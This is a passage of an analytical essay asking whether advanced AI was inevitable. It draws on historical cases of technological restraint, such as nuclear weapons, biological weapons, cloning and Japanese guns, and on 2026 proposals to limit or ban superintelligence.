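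The American government did no better with encryption. In the 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a weapon, which made it illegal to export without a licence, and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials decode private calls. Barnett and colleagues say it prosecuted developers. In the best-known case, it investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his program PGP spread abroad over the internet, but closed the case in 1996 without charging him. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. Secrecy had already failed in this field. British intelligence discovered public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key, in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics published it in 1976.

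Slater's mill and Zimmermann's program show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading once somebody has it, especially when a person can memorize it or copy it for free. But the British and American governments wanted to keep these technologies for themselves, not to prevent anyone from inventing them.

Barnett and colleagues' main example, nuclear weapons, is a better test, because nothing else is nearly as destructive and countries built them despite international efforts to limit them. Fear of rivals plainly drove some of these programmes. The Soviet Union followed the United States, and Pakistan followed India. However, far fewer countries built the bomb than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There turned out to be six or seven, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the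 bomb.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, reports in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Dangerous neighbours gave South Korea and Taiwan strong reasons to want a bomb, but both stopped, mainly because the United States, which protected them, insisted. These cases are good evidence against the idea that every group must adopt whatever makes it stronger, since a powerful state can evidently change the incentives of weaker ones. But they don't show that people could have kept the bomb from existing, because that would have required every programme to stop, including the first.

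### Nuclear power and human cloning

Barnett and colleagues try to explain two cases that seem to contradict their argument. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce electricity. This is reasonable, and Dafoe's mechanism would predict it. However, France built dozens of reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, while its neighbours with the same choice of fuels built far fewer.

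Human cloning is harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain, because there is no other way to produce a copy of a person. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018. No one is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues reply that a country which cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, and that one generation is too short a trial. They are probably right that the long wait makes cloning easy to resist.

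The case of He Jiankui suggests that when one scientist breaks a rule, competition doesn't always force others to follow. In 2018 He, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to imitate him.

### Technologies that people gave up

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, though he says that many need much more study. He thinks such cases are easy to overlook because history books cover the weapons that armies used and give at most a footnote to those that were never built. Two of these overlooked cases are Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima and the American project to put half a billion copper needles into orbit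 to protect military radio.

Many cases on the list are weak evidence of restraint. The American, British and Soviet governments all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy, but it decayed in storage and other weapons worked better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, though the electric cars' short range seems enough to explain it. Other cases are stronger evidence against the argument from competition. English investors long avoided mechanical sawmills, which the Dutch had been running since the 1590s, because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

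Competition pushed Japan to adopt better guns except while its rulers had nobody to fear. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in very large numbers. Warlords who used them well defeated those who didn't. In 1615 the Tokugawa family destroyed its last serious rivals, and its government limited gunmaking to a few licensed workshops and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Japanese firearms hardly changed for more than two centuries. Verfassungsblog overstates these restrictions as a 250-year ban, since farmers kept large numbers of guns to drive wild boar from their crops. Then in 1853 American warships sailed into Edo Bay with artillery that Japan couldn't match. Within fifteen years Japanese domains had bought modern rifles and used them to overthrow the Tokugawa government.

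Biological weapons are a more useful comparison for AI, because the states that gave them up still had enemies. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme and ordered the stocks destroyed. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials worried that poorer countries would copy its biological weapons because they were cheap. A 1972 convention banned biological weapons worldwide but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted this in 1992.

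The Americans had mastered biological weapons, gave them up and did not go back to them, even after they began to suspect that the Soviets were cheating. The Soviets did cheat, as Barnett and colleagues would expect of a rival, but they gained very little, since germs added hardly anything to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads. An agreement without inspectors would be far more dangerous if it covered a technology that let the cheater win.

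In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, looks beyond weapons and argues that people often forgo very valuable technologies out of caution or for ethical reasons. One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. In a 1960s trial, three of the 21 children given an experimental vaccine later developed what looked like rheumatic fever. From 1979 until 2006, the American drug regulator prohibited vaccines made from the bacterium. AI Impacts later collected examples of what it calls resisted technological temptations, including vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, the artificial cooling of the planet.

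These examples are good evidence that people may not pursue a technology even if it would greatly benefit humanity, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of competition. A country with a strep vaccine would have healthier children, but it could not use the vaccine to conquer a neighbour or take its markets, so other countries would be under little pressure to develop one.

Maas thinks AI is harder to restrain than most of the technologies on his list. In past cases where one country or organization held back alone, the technology often needed many years of work with an uncertain result and nothing to sell along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next one, and no single institution controls the field. The evidence supports his conclusion that people hold back more often than pure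 self-interest would predict, but that nobody should count on it.

### Delay and prevention

Barnett and colleagues' essay drew several replies. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved, and he thinks their view excuses people from responsibility for what they build. Drago also has a commercial interest in the debate, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI to assist individuals instead of replacing them.

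Drago's best point is that the claim changes. At first, the claim is that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they become possible. Later, it is that only those offering a quick and overwhelming advantage are impossible to stop. Drago complains that this makes the claim unfalsifiable, because if people leave something unbuilt, a defender can always say that its advantage wasn't overwhelming. The complaint is fair unless the defender says beforehand which technologies qualify. AI would have been on many such lists, since people were describing it as a decisive advantage well before it worked.

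Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Solar panels were once much too expensive to compete with coal, but governments subsidized them because of climate change, manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and solar power is now among the cheapest sources of electricity. (He says renewables supply close to half of the world's electricity, but the share is nearer a third.) People therefore deliberately brought a technology forward years before the market would have. This is called differential technological development, and it includes building a defence before the threat arrives. Drago says AI itself is an example. Google published the transformer when it could have kept it secret, donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a non-profit, and most people there didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed.

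He thinks these choices brought general machine intelligence decades closer. That seems too much, given how close the Google team's rivals were and how quickly chips were getting cheaper. A few years is easier to believe. But even a speedup of a few years counts against the view that people's choices don't affect the order of invention.

Other critics object that a few people at a few moments have had an enormous influence on history. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, there might have been a nuclear war and no AI industry. This shows how much can depend on one person's decision, but it doesn't refute a claim that applies only if research continues.

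Much of this argument confuses delay with prevention. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and deny only that they can do without it altogether. Drago shows that people can change the order in which technologies arrive and the date. Many of Maas's cases are also delays, some lasting centuries. These cases refute the strong claim about order and manner, but not the claim about eventual arrival. But any case of prevention can be described as a delay that hasn't ended yet, so the claim about eventual arrival needs a deadline. In 2026 it is fair to reply that one generation without cloning is too short to count as prevention, but the same reply would be poor in 2300.

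A simple model shows what lasting prevention requires. Suppose that *n* groups are able to build a forbidden technology and that each has a probability *q* of doing so in any one year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody has built it after *t* years is

(1 − q)ⁿᵗ

With *q* at 1%, a ban that has to hold back three groups has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 22% chance of lasting fifty. If it has to hold back thirty, it has a 5% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting fifty. Inspections and penalties would reduce *q*, and groups that see others keeping to the ban may be less tempted to break it.

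Cheaper computing, however, increases *n*. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.7 million in ten years, even if algorithms don't improve. To prevent such a run permanently, a government would have to enforce its ban more strictly every year, on more people. Permanent prevention is therefore much harder than a ten-year delay, though not impossible.

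### When expecting AI helps to bring it about

Robert Merton, who made the study of multiples famous, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He meant a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in a way that makes it true. Jedlička retells Merton's example, in which customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. The bank then fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash.

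Developers who believe that AI is coming anyway can be in a similar position. Vernor Vinge's first argument for the Singularity, in 1983, was about machines. Fisher and Severini explain that ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to be first, because the winner had so much to gain. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

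This can happen even if every developer would prefer that nobody built the machine. Suppose that a developer values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer builds | 2 | 2 |

In a simple model with two developers, holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival builds, while building is worth 2 either way. If a developer thinks the rival will build with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3(1 − p) on average, so building is the better choice when *p* is above one third. Two developers who trust each other to hold back will both do so, but with the same values and knowledge they will both build if each thinks there is an even chance that the other will.

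The Manhattan Project began partly because Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists feared that Germany would get the bomb first and urged the United States to study it. In 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale effort, but the Americans didn't find this out until late 1944. Joseph Rotblat then left the project because he no longer saw a purpose in it. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

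Something similar happened at the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December, giving Google a new competitor and eventually another reason to develop AI faster.

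Company leaders also tell the public that AI is coming. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and confident throughout. Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Each presents AGI as the next stage of a long historical process, mentions risks without letting them alter the conclusion, and describes a future in which companies like his own are indispensable without saying that those companies have something to sell. Altman, for example, puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of disputed research to the words "deep learning worked".

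Barkett's reading of Altman is mostly convincing, though Altman also writes that "human will" paves the path to the new age, which leaves some room for choice. The reading of Amodei is weaker. Barkett quotes him as saying that humanity was already headed somewhere, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but in that passage Amodei is writing about democracy and the rule of law, which he thinks AI could help humanity reach sooner. Two essays are a small sample, and as Barkett acknowledges, a study of the texts can't show whether anybody believed them. The investors and engineers who read them may have had other reasons for joining in.

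A self-reinforcing belief can also be true. If a bank has already lost its depositors' money, a panic only makes it close sooner. In the table above, belief matters because a developer gains less by building alone (2) than if both hold back (3). If building alone were worth 4, because the only company with the machine could dominate every market, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Trust would then make no difference, and only an enforced agreement could stop them.

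Nobody knows which set of numbers is right, and they probably differ between companies. But AI's history suggests that belief in AGI has affected when AI would arrive more than whether it would. The people who developed graphics chips, put text on the web, and discovered backpropagation while studying rocket paths or rounding errors didn't need to believe in AGI. Belief became important when single training runs began to cost tens of millions of dollars and somebody had to expect a return. Since then, companies have found many customers for AI, which is reason enough to keep improving it.

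Expectations can also work against AI. Jedlička argues that people who expect AI to take their work or power may organize against it before it arrives, and that forecasters who extend a trend tend to leave this out. In October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders released a video titled "AI could wipe out the working class", and within a year he was proposing a ban. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses the video.

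### Restraint in late 2026

General-purpose machine intelligence is here or very nearly here, so no law or agreement can now show that it was avoidable. But governments and companies are arguing about whether to go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Their decisions will test the premise that nobody can hold back from a technology that offers a large advantage.

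The most direct proposal came from inside the industry, when Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

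They proposed to measure capability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, a company could train its model to solve harder and harder problems while staying within the limit on text prediction.

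As it stands, this is a plan to control the pace, and Barnett and colleagues have already conceded that delay is possible. It would count against their argument if every leading company, including the Chinese ones, reached a limit without adequate safeguards and stayed there for many years, even though they knew how to go further and the cost of doing so was falling.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Even if the full act became law, it would bind only the United States. If Chinese companies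 then built superintelligence, the ban would become one of Barnett and colleagues' best examples. It would count against them only if it lasted for decades and other capable countries either adopted something like it or could not take advantage of not having one.

Companies agreed to much less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reports that six of them have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary and cover how companies build AI, not whether they build it. They would become evidence of restraint if an auditor's findings led a company to abandon a model that its rivals were willing to build. Trump said in November that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, an example of Dafoe's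 mechanism.

Export controls are a product of the same rivalry. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, even when the data centres are in other countries. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. In October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, but exempted anything already public. Each government is trying to slow the other country down while its own companies continue, much as Britain did with its spinning machines.

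Such controls could still make restraint easier by reducing the number of groups able to train a leading model. But they would count against inevitability only if so few groups had enough chips that they could inspect one another, and if those groups then agreed to stop. This is less far-fetched than it would have been for cotton mills, because nobody could rebuild a chip factory from memory, as Slater did with a mill after crossing the Atlantic.
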